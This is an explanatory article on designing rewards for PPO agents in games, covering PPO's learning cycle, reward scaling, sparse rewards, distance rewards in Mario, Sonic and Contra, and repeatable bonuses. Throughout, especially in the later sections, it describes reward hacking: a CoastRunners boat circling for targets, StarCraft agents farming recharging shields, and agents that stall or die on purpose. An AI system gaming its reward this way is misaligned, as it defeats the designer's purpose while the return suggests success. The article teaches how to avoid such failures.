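# Designing rewards for PPO agents in games, and why it can be harder than the learning algorithm

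## How a PPO agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program receives a numerical reward after each action, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that it collects more reward. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is one such algorithm. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues at OpenAI introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) and tested it on simulated robots and 49 Atari games. According to *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024), it has since become one of the most popular algorithms of its type.

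In a game, a PPO agent's rewards are numbers produced by a reward function, a rule that somebody has to write. With a simple rule, the agent often earns plenty of reward but plays badly. Some practitioners conclude that writing the rule is harder than building the algorithm. Judging that claim requires knowing what the algorithm does with the reward.

### States, actions and return

The agent is the program that plays the game. At each step it receives the game's state, such as the screen image or a list of positions and health points, and picks an action, such as a button press. Its policy maps each state to a probability for each action, and in PPO a neural network computes these probabilities. The reward function then gives the agent a number for that step. An episode is one run of the game, from the start until death, victory or a time limit.

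PPO tries to raise the return, the sum of rewards with later ones discounted:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + γ³rₜ₊₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the setting throughout the PPO paper, a reward of 1 counts as 0.37 if it arrives 100 steps from now and as 0.00004 if it arrives 1,000 steps from now. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum, called the effective horizon, is a rough measure of how far ahead the agent's training reaches, and it is 100 steps for γ = 0.99.

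The effective horizon can be very short for a game. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*, Pleines, Addis and colleagues (2025) used γ = 0.997, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 steps, while their agent needed more than 3,000 steps to beat the first major opponent. A larger γ would extend the horizon, but chance events in thousands of later steps would then affect how the agent judges each action. Pleines and colleagues tried values up to 0.9995 but settled on 0.997.

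### One cycle of PPO

PPO repeats a cycle thousands of times, and each cycle starts by running the current policy in the game. In the Atari experiments, eight copies of the game ran for 128 steps each, so each cycle produced 1,024 steps of training data.

Next, PPO has to work out which actions deserve credit. For this it trains a value function V(s), usually a second output of the same network or a separate one, to predict the return that the current policy will collect from state s. An action was good if things went better than V predicted. The size of that surprise at a single step is

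δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

that is, the reward received plus the discounted prediction for the new state, minus the prediction for the old one. An action can also pay off many steps later, so PPO adds up the surprises that follow it:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The result, Âₜ, estimates the action's advantage, meaning how much better the action was than the policy's average behaviour in that state. The formula is generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) analysed in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, two years before PPO. The parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 0, the estimate uses one step of actual reward and relies on V for everything after that, so errors in V bias it. At λ = 1, it uses the rewards actually received, so errors in V don't bias it, but it is noisy. Values from 0.9 to 0.99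 usually worked best in the 2015 experiments, and the PPO paper uses 0.95.

Suppose an agent in a platform game presses "jump" and reaches a flag in three steps, counting the jump. Reaching the flag gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and nothing else gives any reward. V predicts 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the three states before the flag, so with γ = 0.99 the surprises are 0.094, 0.192 and 0.2. With λ = 0.95, the advantage of the jump is 0.45. The jump gets credit for what followed even though it earned no reward itself.

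Now PPO updates the policy. It compares the new probability of each action with the probability at the time of play, and calls their ratio ρ. The objective, averaged over all steps in the batch, is

min( ρÂ, clip(ρ, 1−ε, 1+ε)Â )

where "clip" forces ρ into the range from 1−ε to 1+ε, and ε is typically 0.2. If the policy originally gave "jump" a probability of 0.25, the term for this step develops as follows.

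| New probability of "jump" | Ratio ρ | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 0.30 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| 0.35 | 1.4 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

Raising the probability increases the objective up to 0.30 and has no further effect in this step. For an action with an advantage of −0.45, lowering the probability increases the objective until the probability reaches 0.20. Taking the minimum matters when an update has moved the probability in the wrong direction. If the probability of the bad action has risen to 0.35, the unclipped term is −0.63 and the clipped term is −0.54. PPO uses −0.63, so lowering the probability still increases the objective.

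PPO limits how far each update moves the policy because it reuses each batch for several passes, and the advantages describe the policy that collected the batch, not the one being updated. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random play got 0 and the best run got 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit at all. The second average was negative because the agent did far worse than random on one task. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* that the ratios regularly overshoot the clipping range, and that a version without clipping came close to PPO's scores once they had tuned other implementation details.

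The full objective also includes the prediction error of V and, often, a small bonus for randomness in the policy. After the update, PPO discards the batch and collects a new one by playing with the updated policy.

### What the size of a reward does

Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy unchanged, because every return also grows tenfold, but it can change learning a great deal. V must then predict numbers ten times as large, and van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) showed in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that under plain gradient descent the updates to a network's lower layers grow with the square of those numbers. They trained a different algorithm, Double DQN, on 57 Atari games with the raw scores as rewards. The typical size of its updates varied between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single step size could suit them all.

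PPO implementations therefore rescale rewards. The standard code that Engstrom and colleagues examined divides each reward by the standard deviation of a running discounted sum of rewards. Most implementations also normalise the advantages, which keeps the size of the policy update steady, but without reward scaling V would still have to predict large numbers. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* (2020), reward scaling more than doubled the average reward on three simulated walking tasks. Multiplying rewards by a constant worked as well as the more elaborate scheme.

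Adding a constant to the reward at every step can change what the agent learns. A fixed bonus rewards it for making the episode last, and a fixed penalty rewards it for ending the episode early. The 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues gives its two-legged robot a bonus of 0.2 per step, because the penalties for effort might otherwise teach it to end episodes as quickly as possible by falling over. The standard PPO code divides rewards but doesn't subtract their mean, which would add a constant and could create such an incentive by accident.

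Scaling also doesn't change the relative sizes of the reward terms, which determine what the agent learns to prefer. Suppose an agent is next to the finish, which gives a reward of 100, and 30 nearby coins worth 1 each take 20 steps to collect. With γ = 0.99, finishing at once is worth 100, while collecting the coins first is worth about 109 (27 from the coins and 82 from the delayed finish), so the best policy is to collect the coins first. If each coin is worth 0.5 instead, the detour is worth about 95, and finishing at once is best. The designer may not have thought about whether a coin should be worth 1 or 0.5.

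Real agents can be this sensitive. Pleines and colleagues gave their agent a reward of 0.005 for each new map square it visited. When they multiplied that reward by ten and changed nothing else, the share of runs that beat the first major opponent fell from 99% to 4%.

Clipping rewards (a separate operation from clipping ρ) changes their relative sizes. Atari researchers commonly limit every reward to between −1 and +1. Eating a ghost in *Ms. Pac-Man* can bring 1,600 points, but after clipping it earns the same reward as eating a pellet, and van Hasselt and colleagues found that an agent trained this way did not favor ghosts over pellets. When they replaced clipping with adaptive rescaling, the agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) names *Bowling* and *Skiing* as games that clipping can make impossible to solve.

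Training on unclipped rewards does not always produce a higher score. In *Time Pilot*, the unclipped agent learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent shot at anything that moved and ended up with more points. Van Hasselt and colleagues attribute this partly to the discount factor, which made both agents too short-sighted to benefit from the strategy that looked better. PPO code usually clips at a looser ±5 or ±10, which leaves ordinary rewards intact but trims rare large ones, including the reward for winning in some games.

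### The designer's purpose and the training reward

The designer's purpose is not part of the cycle. The surprise δ contains rewards and predictions of rewards, the advantage adds up surprises, and the objective multiplies advantages by ratios of probabilities. If two designers want different things from a game but write the same reward function, PPO will train the same agent for both, apart from random variation.

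The task metric measures what the designer wants, such as levels finished or matches won, while the training reward is the number given to PPO. Pleines and colleagues, for example, judged their agent by the share of story milestones it completed, but trained it on a sum of small rewards for events, exploration, healing and stronger Pokémon. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that even when the reward is the game's own score, reward clipping and discounting make the training objective different from the one used for evaluation.

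The obvious remedy is to reward the agent only for the task metric, and this sometimes works. In a two-player game such as Go, somebody wins every match, so an agent that plays against itself gets informative rewards from the start of training. In Atari *Pong*, points are scored often, and PPO averaged 20.7 out of a possible 21.

In most tasks, reward is harder to find. Suppose success requires one exact sequence of 20 choices among 4 buttons. Random play finds it with probability 4⁻²⁰, about 9 in 10 trillion. Ten million steps, the length of the Atari experiments in the PPO paper, allow 500,000 attempts, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about one in two million. Until then every reward is zero. V learns to predict zero, so its prediction errors and the advantages fall to zero, and the update has no direction. *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement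 Learning* (Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi, 2023) describes the resulting trap, in which all actions look equally good and the agent keeps choosing at random, even though random choice has failed to find the reward.

Few games demand a single exact sequence, so the figure is an extreme case, but the problem does occur in real games. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb, jump and dodge for a long time before scoring anything, PPO averaged 42 points, while the human record is 1.3 million. On *Venture* it averaged 0. With the same settings, PPO nearly reached the maximum score on *Pong*.

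Rewards are sparse if they arrive rarely, for instance only at the end, and dense if they arrive at most steps. If each correct choice in the sequence of 20 earned a small reward, the agent would need about four tries to find each one, or some 80 tries altogether if it kept what it had learned, instead of roughly a trillion with a sparse reward. Dense rewards also shorten the delay between a decision and its reward. With γ = 0.99, a reward 3,000 steps away is worth about 10⁻¹³ of its value at the start, so an early decision gets practically no credit for it, even in a run that wins, whereas a reward 50 steps away keeps 60% of its value.

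The designer rarely knows the correct choices; if they did, they could write the agent by hand. So they reward something that is easy to measure and tends to go along with success, such as distance covered, points scored or enemies defeated. This is called a proxy reward, and it can lead to reward hacking, where the agent earns high reward through behaviour that fails the reward's purpose. In the racing game *CoastRunners*, for example, a boat circled to collect bonus targets instead of finishing the race. An agent that scores badly on both the reward and the task metric has not learned yet, so its failure does not count as reward hacking.

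Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy reward unhackable if raising its expected return can never lower the expected true return. They prove that almost no proxy meets this standard when all possible policies are considered, including those that choose at random. The only exceptions are proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, and cases where one of the two rewards is constant, which makes that reward useless for training. Leaving terms out of the reward to make it simpler and safer usually does not help either.

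This worst-case result shows that some policy gains on the proxy and loses on the task, but PPO may never find that policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a definition closer to practice that starts from a base policy, such as typical human play. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations the base policy visits, but may diverge from it elsewhere. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For example, among people who play a platform game normally, those who get further to the right also finish more levels, but PPO training can lead the agent into situations where this correlation no longer holds.

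## Paying the agent to move forward

In most platform games, levels run from left to right, so designers often begin with a forward-progress reward, which is based on the distance the agent covers. This is a sensible first choice because the reward is dense. Even an agent that presses buttons at random sometimes moves right and earns something. A program can also read the character's position directly from the game's memory, and an agent can't reach the end of a level without covering the distance.

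A typical formula comes from a package by Christian Kauten that lets learning algorithms play *Super Mario Bros.* According to PyPI's *Super Mario Bros. for OpenAI Gym*, the package's page on the public index of Python software, the reward for each step is

r = v + c + d

- v is the change in Mario's horizontal position, which is positive if he moves right and negative if he moves left.
- c is a time cost, which is negative whenever the game clock ticks and 0 otherwise.
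- d is −15 if Mario dies and 0 otherwise.

The package then clips the sum to between −15 and 15. If Mario moves three units to the right while the clock ticks once, the agent gets 3 − 1 = 2. If he stands still during the tick, the agent gets −1, which discourages waiting.

According to the documentation, the formula assumes that the aim of the game is to get as far right as possible, as fast as possible, without dying. The agent gets no extra reward for reaching the flag at the end of the level, collecting coins or scoring points, although the package reports all three to the program at every step. Farama Foundation's *MO-Supermario*, a variant of the same environment, returns five separate numbers for distance, time, death, coins and enemies, so its users have to decide how much a coin is worth in units of distance.

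Kauten's formula also penalizes the agent for moving left, at the same rate as it rewards moving right. Walking back 15 units loses as much reward as the death penalty, though dying also ends the chance to earn more. The penalty for moving left does little harm in levels where the agent never needs to go left, but some levels require it.

### Sonic in the labyrinth

In *Gotta Learn Fast*, Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018) built a benchmark at OpenAI from 58 levels of three *Sonic the Hedgehog* games. Until the agent finishes a level, its total reward is proportional to how far Sonic is to the right of his starting point, scaled so that covering the whole level earns 9,000 points, whatever its length. Finishing earns a speed bonus, which falls steadily from 1,000 points for an instant finish to zero at 4,500 steps, or about five minutes.

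In Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, Sonic first runs right and earns points. He then has to go left, and he loses points with every step. When he moves right again, his total stays below its earlier peak for a while. An average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through this stretch.

The agent acts about 15 times a second, so the stretch lasts 300 to 450 steps, which is a very long time for a PPO agent. With γ = 0.99, the value Nichol and colleagues used, a point earned 300 steps from now counts as 0.05, and one earned 450 steps from now as 0.01. The losses from going left come first and count almost in full, so an agent that stays at the turning point can have a higher discounted return than one that goes on to finish the level.

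Discounting also removes most of the speed bonus's value, as Nichol and colleagues suspected. An agent that finishes in 1,500 steps gets a bonus of 667 points, but its discounted value at the start of the level is about 0.0002. The agent still has a reason to hurry, because distance covered sooner is discounted less.

To deal with the backtracking, Nichol and colleagues changed the training reward. The agent now earned points only when Sonic got further right than he had been before in the same episode, and it lost none when he went left. They report a sizable improvement but don't give a figure.

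They also point out that the new reward gives the agent no information about when or how to go back. While Sonic moves left through the labyrinth, every reward is zero, just as it would be if he ran into a wall. The screen doesn't show his maximum position, so an agent that sees only the screen can't always tell whether its next steps to the right will earn a reward.

Even with the fix, scores varied widely between levels. After training on 47 levels at once, a PPO agent scored about 9,870 and 9,900 on the two acts of Emerald Hill Zone, but only 1,338 on Act 2 of Labyrinth Zone, which corresponds to roughly 15% of the distance. Levels also differ in their enemies and traps, so the need to turn back probably explains only part of the gap. According to OpenAI's *retro contest results*, one team in a later contest added a reward for reaching screens the agent had not seen before. This can at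 least reward the agent during a detour.

The benchmark was already favorable to distance rewards. Nichol and colleagues left out levels that were incompatible with their reward function and ended levels before the boss fights. That is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but someone who wants an agent to finish a particular game can't remove the parts that don't suit the reward.

### A corridor with a locked door

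A small example separates the effect of the fix from that of the discount factor. A corridor has cells numbered 0 to 20. The agent starts at 5, the exit is at 20, and a locked door blocks the way at 10. The key is at 0, behind the agent. Each step moves the agent one cell, and there is no time penalty.

Under the displacement reward, the agent gets +1 for each cell it moves right and −1 for each cell it moves left. Under the new-maximum reward, it gets +1 only for each cell it moves beyond its previous maximum. The table gives the discounted return of three plans.

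| Plan | Steps | Displacement, γ = 0.9 | New maximum, γ = 0.9 | Displacement, γ = 0.99 | New maximum, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the door and stop | 5 | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.90 | 4.90 |
| Key, then exit | 25 | 1.09 | 2.77 | 12.42 | 12.66 |
| Door, then key, then exit | 35 | 2.06 | 4.56 | 11.47 | 12.34 |

With the displacement reward and γ = 0.9, an agent that fetches the key first begins with five steps to the left, which contribute −4.10 to the return. The 20 steps from the key to the exit would contribute 8.78 if they began at once, but they begin five steps later, so they contribute 0.9⁵ × 8.78 = 5.19. The return is 5.19 − 4.10 = 1.09.

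With this reward and discount factor, the best of the three plans is to walk to the door and stop. An agent at the door would lose 3.45 by going back for the key and then on to the exit, and nothing by staying. More training wouldn't help, because an agent that stops at the door has already learned the plan with the highest return.

The new-maximum reward repairs this. The trip from the door to the key and on to the exit is now worth +0.79, so finishing beats stopping. That holds for any γ above zero: the agent never pays for going back, and the new cells beyond the door always add something. (A time cost or a risk of dying on the way could still tip the balance.)

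But at γ = 0.9 the best plan is still inefficient. The agent walks to the locked door, turns round, fetches the key and comes back, which takes 35 steps instead of 25. Going to the door first gives the agent the reward for the five cells before it immediately, and discounting makes that reward worth more now than ten steps later. At γ = 0.99 the delay matters less, and fetching the key first is the best plan under both rewards.

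For some values of γ, the new-maximum reward even leads to the worse route when the displacement reward does not. At γ = 0.95, the displacement reward favours fetching the key first (5.40, against 4.52 for stopping and 4.26 for going to the door first), while the new-maximum reward favours going to the door first, by 6.75 to 6.43. The wasted trip is more attractive under the new-maximum reward because the agent keeps the points it earned on the way to the door, which it would lose under displacement when it turned round.

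The outcome depends on how long the detour is compared with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.9 the horizon is 10 steps, and the round trip from the door to the key takes 20. The Sonic agents used γ = 0.99, but the stretch in Labyrinth Zone takes three to four and a half times their effective horizon, so their situation is closer to the γ = 0.9 columns than to the γ = 0.99 ones.

The table also assumes that the agent already knows all three plans, but PPO has to discover them by playing. At the start, an agent that moves left or right at random easily finds the key, reaching it before the door in half of all episodes. But moving right is rewarded immediately. If the agent learns to choose right 90% of the time before it learns what the key is for, it will reach the key before the door in only about one episode in 59,000. Raising γ makes the good plan more valuable but doesn't make it easier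 to find.

Some designers try a third version, in which steps to the right earn +1 and steps to the left earn 0. This is a mistake if the agent can cover the same ground twice, because it can walk to the door and then step back and forth in front of it, earning a point every second step. Without a time limit, this loop is worth 6.89 at γ = 0.9, against 5.90 for the better of the two plans that finish. At γ = 0.99 it is worth 52.2 against 20.6, so looking further ahead makes the problem worse. The displacement reward avoids the loop by penalizing steps back, and the new-maximum reward avoids it by rewarding each cell only once. Potential-based shaping, which a later section explains, avoids it by a more general rule.

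### When the counter changes its meaning

A distance reward can work in one level and become useless in the next, as a developer's project log from early 2026 shows. In *1. Baseline* (2026), the developer trained a PPO agent on level 1 of *Contra*, a shooter for the Nintendo Entertainment System, for 32 million steps with γ = 0.99 and the following reward.

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Moving forward | 0.1 per unit of distance, for at most 3 units per step |
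| Increase in the game's score | The increase |
| No new maximum distance for more than 20 steps | −0.05 per step |
| Losing a life | −20 |
| Running out of time (4,000 steps) | −50 |
| Winning | +100 |

This rule doesn't penalize moving back, but the screen in level 1 scrolls only forward, so an agent whose distance is read from the scroll counter can't be rewarded twice for covering the same ground. The agent learned to run, jump over obstacles and shoot enemies, but it could not beat the boss. In two test runs it got as far as 2,838 and 3,072 units, close to the end of the level, and earned more than two thirds of its reward from distance.

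The developer attributes this to the agent's choice of weapon. Shortly before the boss, the agent walked into a capsule that replaced its spread gun with a laser, which is nearly useless in that fight. The capsule gave a few points immediately, but the consequences of switching weapons came hundreds of steps later, so they hardly counted with γ = 0.99.

The reward was also badly suited to the fight. The screen stops moving during a boss fight, so the agent can't earn anything for distance, but the penalty for failing to advance still applies. A fight that lasts 420 steps loses the agent 20 points, the same as losing a life, however well it is doing.

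The developer's next method gives some evidence that the missing reward was an obstacle. Instead of training a network, the developer had a program search through random sequences of 16 actions and keep the best. In *3. Action Test* (2026), the search did well while the screen scrolled and points came in steadily, but it failed at the boss, who takes many hits before any points appear. So the developer looked through the game's memory and found three counters that record hits on the boss's two cannons and its core. *4. Action Test* (2026) used the same basic search but gave it a point for every hit. The search then beat the boss with the spread gun, though it still struggled with the standard rifle.

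With further work on the reward, the PPO agent eventually beat level 1 too, and the developer moved on to level 2, where the player walks into the screen from room to room. *6. The First Setback* (2026) reports that the scroll counter, which had measured distance in level 1, was a room number here and rose by 256 each time the player entered the next room. Under the level 1 formula, entering a room would count as 3 units and earn 0.3, the same as a single step of fast running, and the agent would earn nothing more until it reached the next room.

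The player must hit a target eight times to open the door to the next room. The developer found the target's health in memory and added a small reward for each hit, but training still failed because the agent kept dying before it landed enough hits to learn from. The developer concluded that standard PPO with an image-processing network is unsuitable for *Contra* and that a different learning method is needed. The next entry, *7. Behavior Cloning* (2026), proposes first training a network to imitate recorded human play, and says that reward shaping helps only "at the margin" if the agent starts from random behaviour.

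The evidence doesn't fully support this verdict. The developer's first entry mentions another PPO agent that beats the level 1 boss. According to *2. Enhance Boss Fight Training* (2026), one of the project's long training runs failed because of a programming error: the agent held the fire button down permanently, but the standard rifle fires only once per press. In level 2, the agent still got no reward for approaching the target or lining up a shot, so the reward, PPO's way of exploring, or both could have caused the failure. Imitation might well be quicker, but the log doesn't show that PPO would have failed with a better reward for level 2.

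### Where distance works

A distance reward can be hard to improve on when the route is nearly straight. In *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros*, Ponnock and Ho (2026) rebuilt the game's first level as a grid and removed the option of moving left, since the goal is always to the right. The agent received 0.5 for each step to the right, 100 for reaching the flag, and −50 for dying. They chose these amounts so that the distance reward, which totals about 50 over the level, would guide the agent without outweighing the flag reward. Discounted to the start of the level with γ = 0.99, the flag reward is worth about 37 and the distance reward about 32.

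Ponnock and Ho tested four learning algorithms, though not PPO. Three that store a separate value for every situation won at least 98.8% of their last 500 episodes on a version without enemies. The fourth, DQN, which uses a neural network, won only 10.6% with the same reward. It reached 93.4% after they added blocks that earned a few points each. They blame the low win rate on early deaths, whose large penalties filled the store of past experience that DQN learns from. PPO has no such store, but the result still shows that a straight route and a dense reward don't guarantee success.

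Rewarding forward movement seems best suited to a game in which distance is the score. In *Hill Climb Racing*, the player tries to drive a car as far as possible over hills. Zheng (2024) trained PPO agents in a copy of this game for *Exploring algorithmic approaches to best the game Hill Climb Racing*, and compared a reward for new maximum distance with rewards for pressing the accelerator and for turning the wheels forward. When the agent could only accelerate, reverse or do nothing, the distance reward gave the best scores. Agents rewarded for turning their wheels drove slowly, because every step with the wheels turning earned another point.

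The result changed when the agent could set the speed of the wheels directly. The best agent rewarded for wheel speed averaged 773 out of 1,000, while the best agents rewarded for distance averaged 528 with this control and 574 with the simpler one. Zheng suggests that the wheel-speed reward was easier to learn from because the agent directly controlled the quantity being rewarded. The wheel-speed agent still drove slowly, taking about 13,000 steps per run against 2,300 for the better distance agent. This is a single student project, but it shows that another reward can train a better agent even when distance is exactly what the designer wants.

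Designers who want more than speed can also reward distance in larger increments. In *Stack more levels*, Arimura, Li and Togelius (2026) divided Mario levels into segments 16 tiles long and gave their PPO agents 1 point for reaching each new segment and 5 for winning. The agent can then move around within a segment without a constant incentive to go right. A "runner" got only these rewards, while a "collector" also got 2.5 points for each coin or power-up.

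After training on 50,000 levels, each agent was tested on 1,000 new ones, with a level counted as won if at least one of ten attempts succeeded. The runner won 64.8% of the levels and picked up a quarter of the coins, while the collector won 85.5% and picked up 84.5% of the coins. The agent with a reason to make detours finished more levels than the one rewarded only for progress. Perhaps the power-ups kept it alive, or the extra rewards made learning easier. Arimura and colleagues didn't train comparable agents with a continuous distance reward, so the experiment doesn't show how much the segments contributed.

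Taken together, these cases suggest that a forward-progress reward works under the following conditions:

- The designer measures distance along the route. In the Atari game *Kangaroo*, the player has to cross a series of platforms to reach a young kangaroo at the top. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a reward that pays for moving left on every second platform and right on the others, plus a smaller amount for climbing. This requires the designer to know the route in advance.
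- No obstacle forces the agent into a long detour relative to its effective horizon. Distance to a target has the same weakness as distance to the right. In *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019), simulated agents paid a penalty at every step for their distance from a goal behind a barrier. Heading straight for the goal improved the reward at first and then left them stuck. Only one of the methods tested, which encouraged agents to behave differently from one another, reached the goal in both of the paper's environments.
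- The position counter keeps its meaning for the whole game, including levels with a different camera angle.
- The agent can't collect the reward for the same stretch repeatedly.
- Other rewards cover the places where the agent has to stop and do something, such as fight a boss or open a door, and no penalty for standing still works against them.

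## Bonuses the agent can keep collecting

Many other rewards have the same fault as a distance reward that an agent can earn twice for the same stretch. An agent may be able to repeatedly earn points for hitting targets, damaging enemies, staying alive or seeing something new without getting closer to finishing the task. Even a small bonus, if it never runs out, can add up to more than a large reward that the agent can get only by ending the episode.

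### What a loop is worth

Suppose a goal is 10 steps away, gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. To help the agent find it, the designer adds 1 for each step closer. Stepping back costs nothing, and there is no time limit. The agent can walk to the goal, which is worth

(1 − γ¹⁰)/(1 − γ) + 10γ⁹

or it can step forward and back for ever, earning 1 every second step, which is worth

1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²)

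| γ | Walking to the goal | Stepping back and forth | Goal reward needed to beat the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10.39 | 5.26 | any |
| 0.97 | 16.35 | 16.92 | 10.7 |
| 0.99 | 18.70 | 50.25 | 44.5 |
| 0.999 | 19.87 | 500.25 | 494.7 |

As with the loop in front of the locked door, a larger γ makes the agent do worse. Walking to the goal is worth at most 20 for any γ, but the value of the loop grows with the effective horizon. At γ = 0.99, the loop is worth more even when the agent is one step from the goal, where going in is worth 11 and turning round is worth 49.75. In the corridor, a larger γ made the agent more willing to fetch the key, so a designer who raises γ to solve that problem can cause this one.

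PPO can find this loop without luck. An agent that moves at random takes half its steps towards the goal, so it averages 0.5 reward per step before it has learned anything. If it happens to reach the goal early, the bonuses stop and its return is lower than usual, so it learns to avoid the goal.

In general, a loop that gives a reward of c every k steps is worth c/(1 − γᵏ), or roughly c/k times the effective horizon if the loop is short. Before training starts, a designer can compare this value with the reward for finishing. A penalty of 1 for each step back would reduce the value of the loop in the example to about 0.5. The next section explains how potential-based shaping cancels loops.

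### Targets, shields and monsters

The best-known loop comes from the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*. Players score by hitting targets along the route, which reappear after a while, and get no points for progress around the course. Most people would still say the aim is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the company included the game in an internal benchmark because it assumed the score would reflect the aim of finishing.

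The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, arriving each time just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. It didn't finish the race, but on average it scored 20 percent more than human players, and more than is possible by completing the course normally.

The experiment took place before PPO existed, and the loop does not depend on a particular algorithm. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe the points for targets as a shaping reward that changed the best policy, and they blame the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. However, the points were the game's own score, not something added to help the agent learn. That score works well enough for people who already know they are supposed to win a race.

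The formula alone would not have revealed the problem either. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) points out that the agent would probably not have learned to circle on a track without the lagoon or with the targets placed elsewhere. To find loops like this one, the designer has to know which objects in the game reappear and how far apart they are.

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (2019) is a set of small *StarCraft II* battles in which each agent controls one unit and the team has to defeat all its opponents. By default, the team earns reward for damaging and killing enemies, plus a bonus for winning. But units of one race, the Protoss, have shields that recharge. Mikayel Samvelyan, who helped build the benchmark, told Dharna and colleagues that agents spared enemy Protoss units they could have killed, let the shields recover and then damaged them again.

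For example, if an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, destroying it at once yields 150 points of damage. Leaving it alive makes another 50 available each time the shield fully recharges.

*Off-Policy Correction For Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a training run in which this seems to have happened. Three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, fought five Zealots, which are stronger at close range. The agents, trained with an algorithm called MA-Trace, soon won almost every battle. Then their average return rose quickly while their win rate fell and became unstable. Of the benchmark's 14 scenarios, this was the only one that MA-Trace failed to master.

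The paper infers the cause from the rules and the two curves, but Samvelyan's account makes the inference plausible. Stalkers win by shooting and then retreating, so the enemies' shields probably recover a little even in good play. The agents only had to retreat for longer to let the shields recover more. A designer who watched only the return would have thought training was going better than ever.

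The evidence from *NetHack* is less clear. In this text-based dungeon game, the player descends through more than 50 levels, retrieves an amulet and climbs back out. Winning is so rare that an agent rewarded only for winning would learn nothing, so researchers usually reward increases in the game's score, which depends on depth, kills, gold and knowledge of objects. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on the early levels and kill monsters instead of making progress.

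According to *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues, 2022), the competition ranked entries by number of wins and then by median score. No entry came close to winning, so the median score determined the ranking. Some entries stayed on the top levels, which the organisers describe as an intentional restriction that protected weak characters from dangerous monsters. The three best entries were hand-written programs that didn't learn from reward, so staying on the top levels shows how people respond to a score at least as much as how learning algorithms do.

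Many characters that stayed near the surface also starved, because characters that don't explore run out of food. The winning program's median score was 5,300, while human players who win the game average 6.98 million. High scores usually go with good play, but a player can win with as few as 12,200 points, and some experts try to win with the lowest possible score.

Agents that did learn from the score also went down into the dungeon, at least for a while. In *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), agents playing a monk reached dungeon level 5.4 on average, and the deepest run got to level 11. According to the paper, however, a score-based reward is probably not enough to solve the game. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still trains agents on increases in the score but measures their progress towards winning separately.

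### Survival bonuses and time penalties

A survival bonus is a loop one step long, because the agent earns it just by staying in the game. Let b be the bonus per step and G the reward for finishing, which ends the episode. An agent next to the finish can go in and get b + G, or it can stay alive for ever and get b/(1 − γ). Stalling is better if

G < γb/(1 − γ)

The same condition applies further from the finish, because the agent collects the same bonuses on the way whether it then finishes or stalls. With γ = 0.99, the reward for finishing must exceed 99 times the bonus. If finishing gives 50, stalling gives the higher return when the bonus is 1, but finishing does when the bonus is 0.1.

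A time limit only partly solves the problem, because the inequality also determines whether delaying the finish by one step increases the agent's return. If the bonus is too large, the agent will wait in front of the finish for as long as it safely can and enter just before time runs out.

Time penalties have the opposite effect. Let p be the penalty per step and D the penalty for dying. An agent that hasn't learned how to finish loses p/(1 − γ) by staying alive for ever and p + D by dying at once. Dying is better if

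D < γp/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the death penalty has to be more than 99 times the time penalty to prevent this. The *Contra* reward in the previous section meets this condition because it subtracted 0.05 per step for standing still and 20 for losing a life, well above the threshold of 4.95.

If the agent does know how to finish, the outcome depends on how far away the finish is. For n steps, dying at once is better if

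D + γⁿ⁻¹G < γp(1 − γⁿ⁻¹)/(1 − γ)

With a time penalty of 0.1 per step, a death penalty of 5, a finishing reward of 10 and γ = 0.99, dying at once gives a discounted return of −5.10. Finishing in 50 steps gives 2.16, so the agent should keep playing, but finishing in 300 steps gives −9.01, so it does better by dying at once. The same reward function can therefore work in a short level but lead the agent to die on purpose in a long one. A larger death penalty removes this incentive, though it may also make the agent avoid dangers it has to face.

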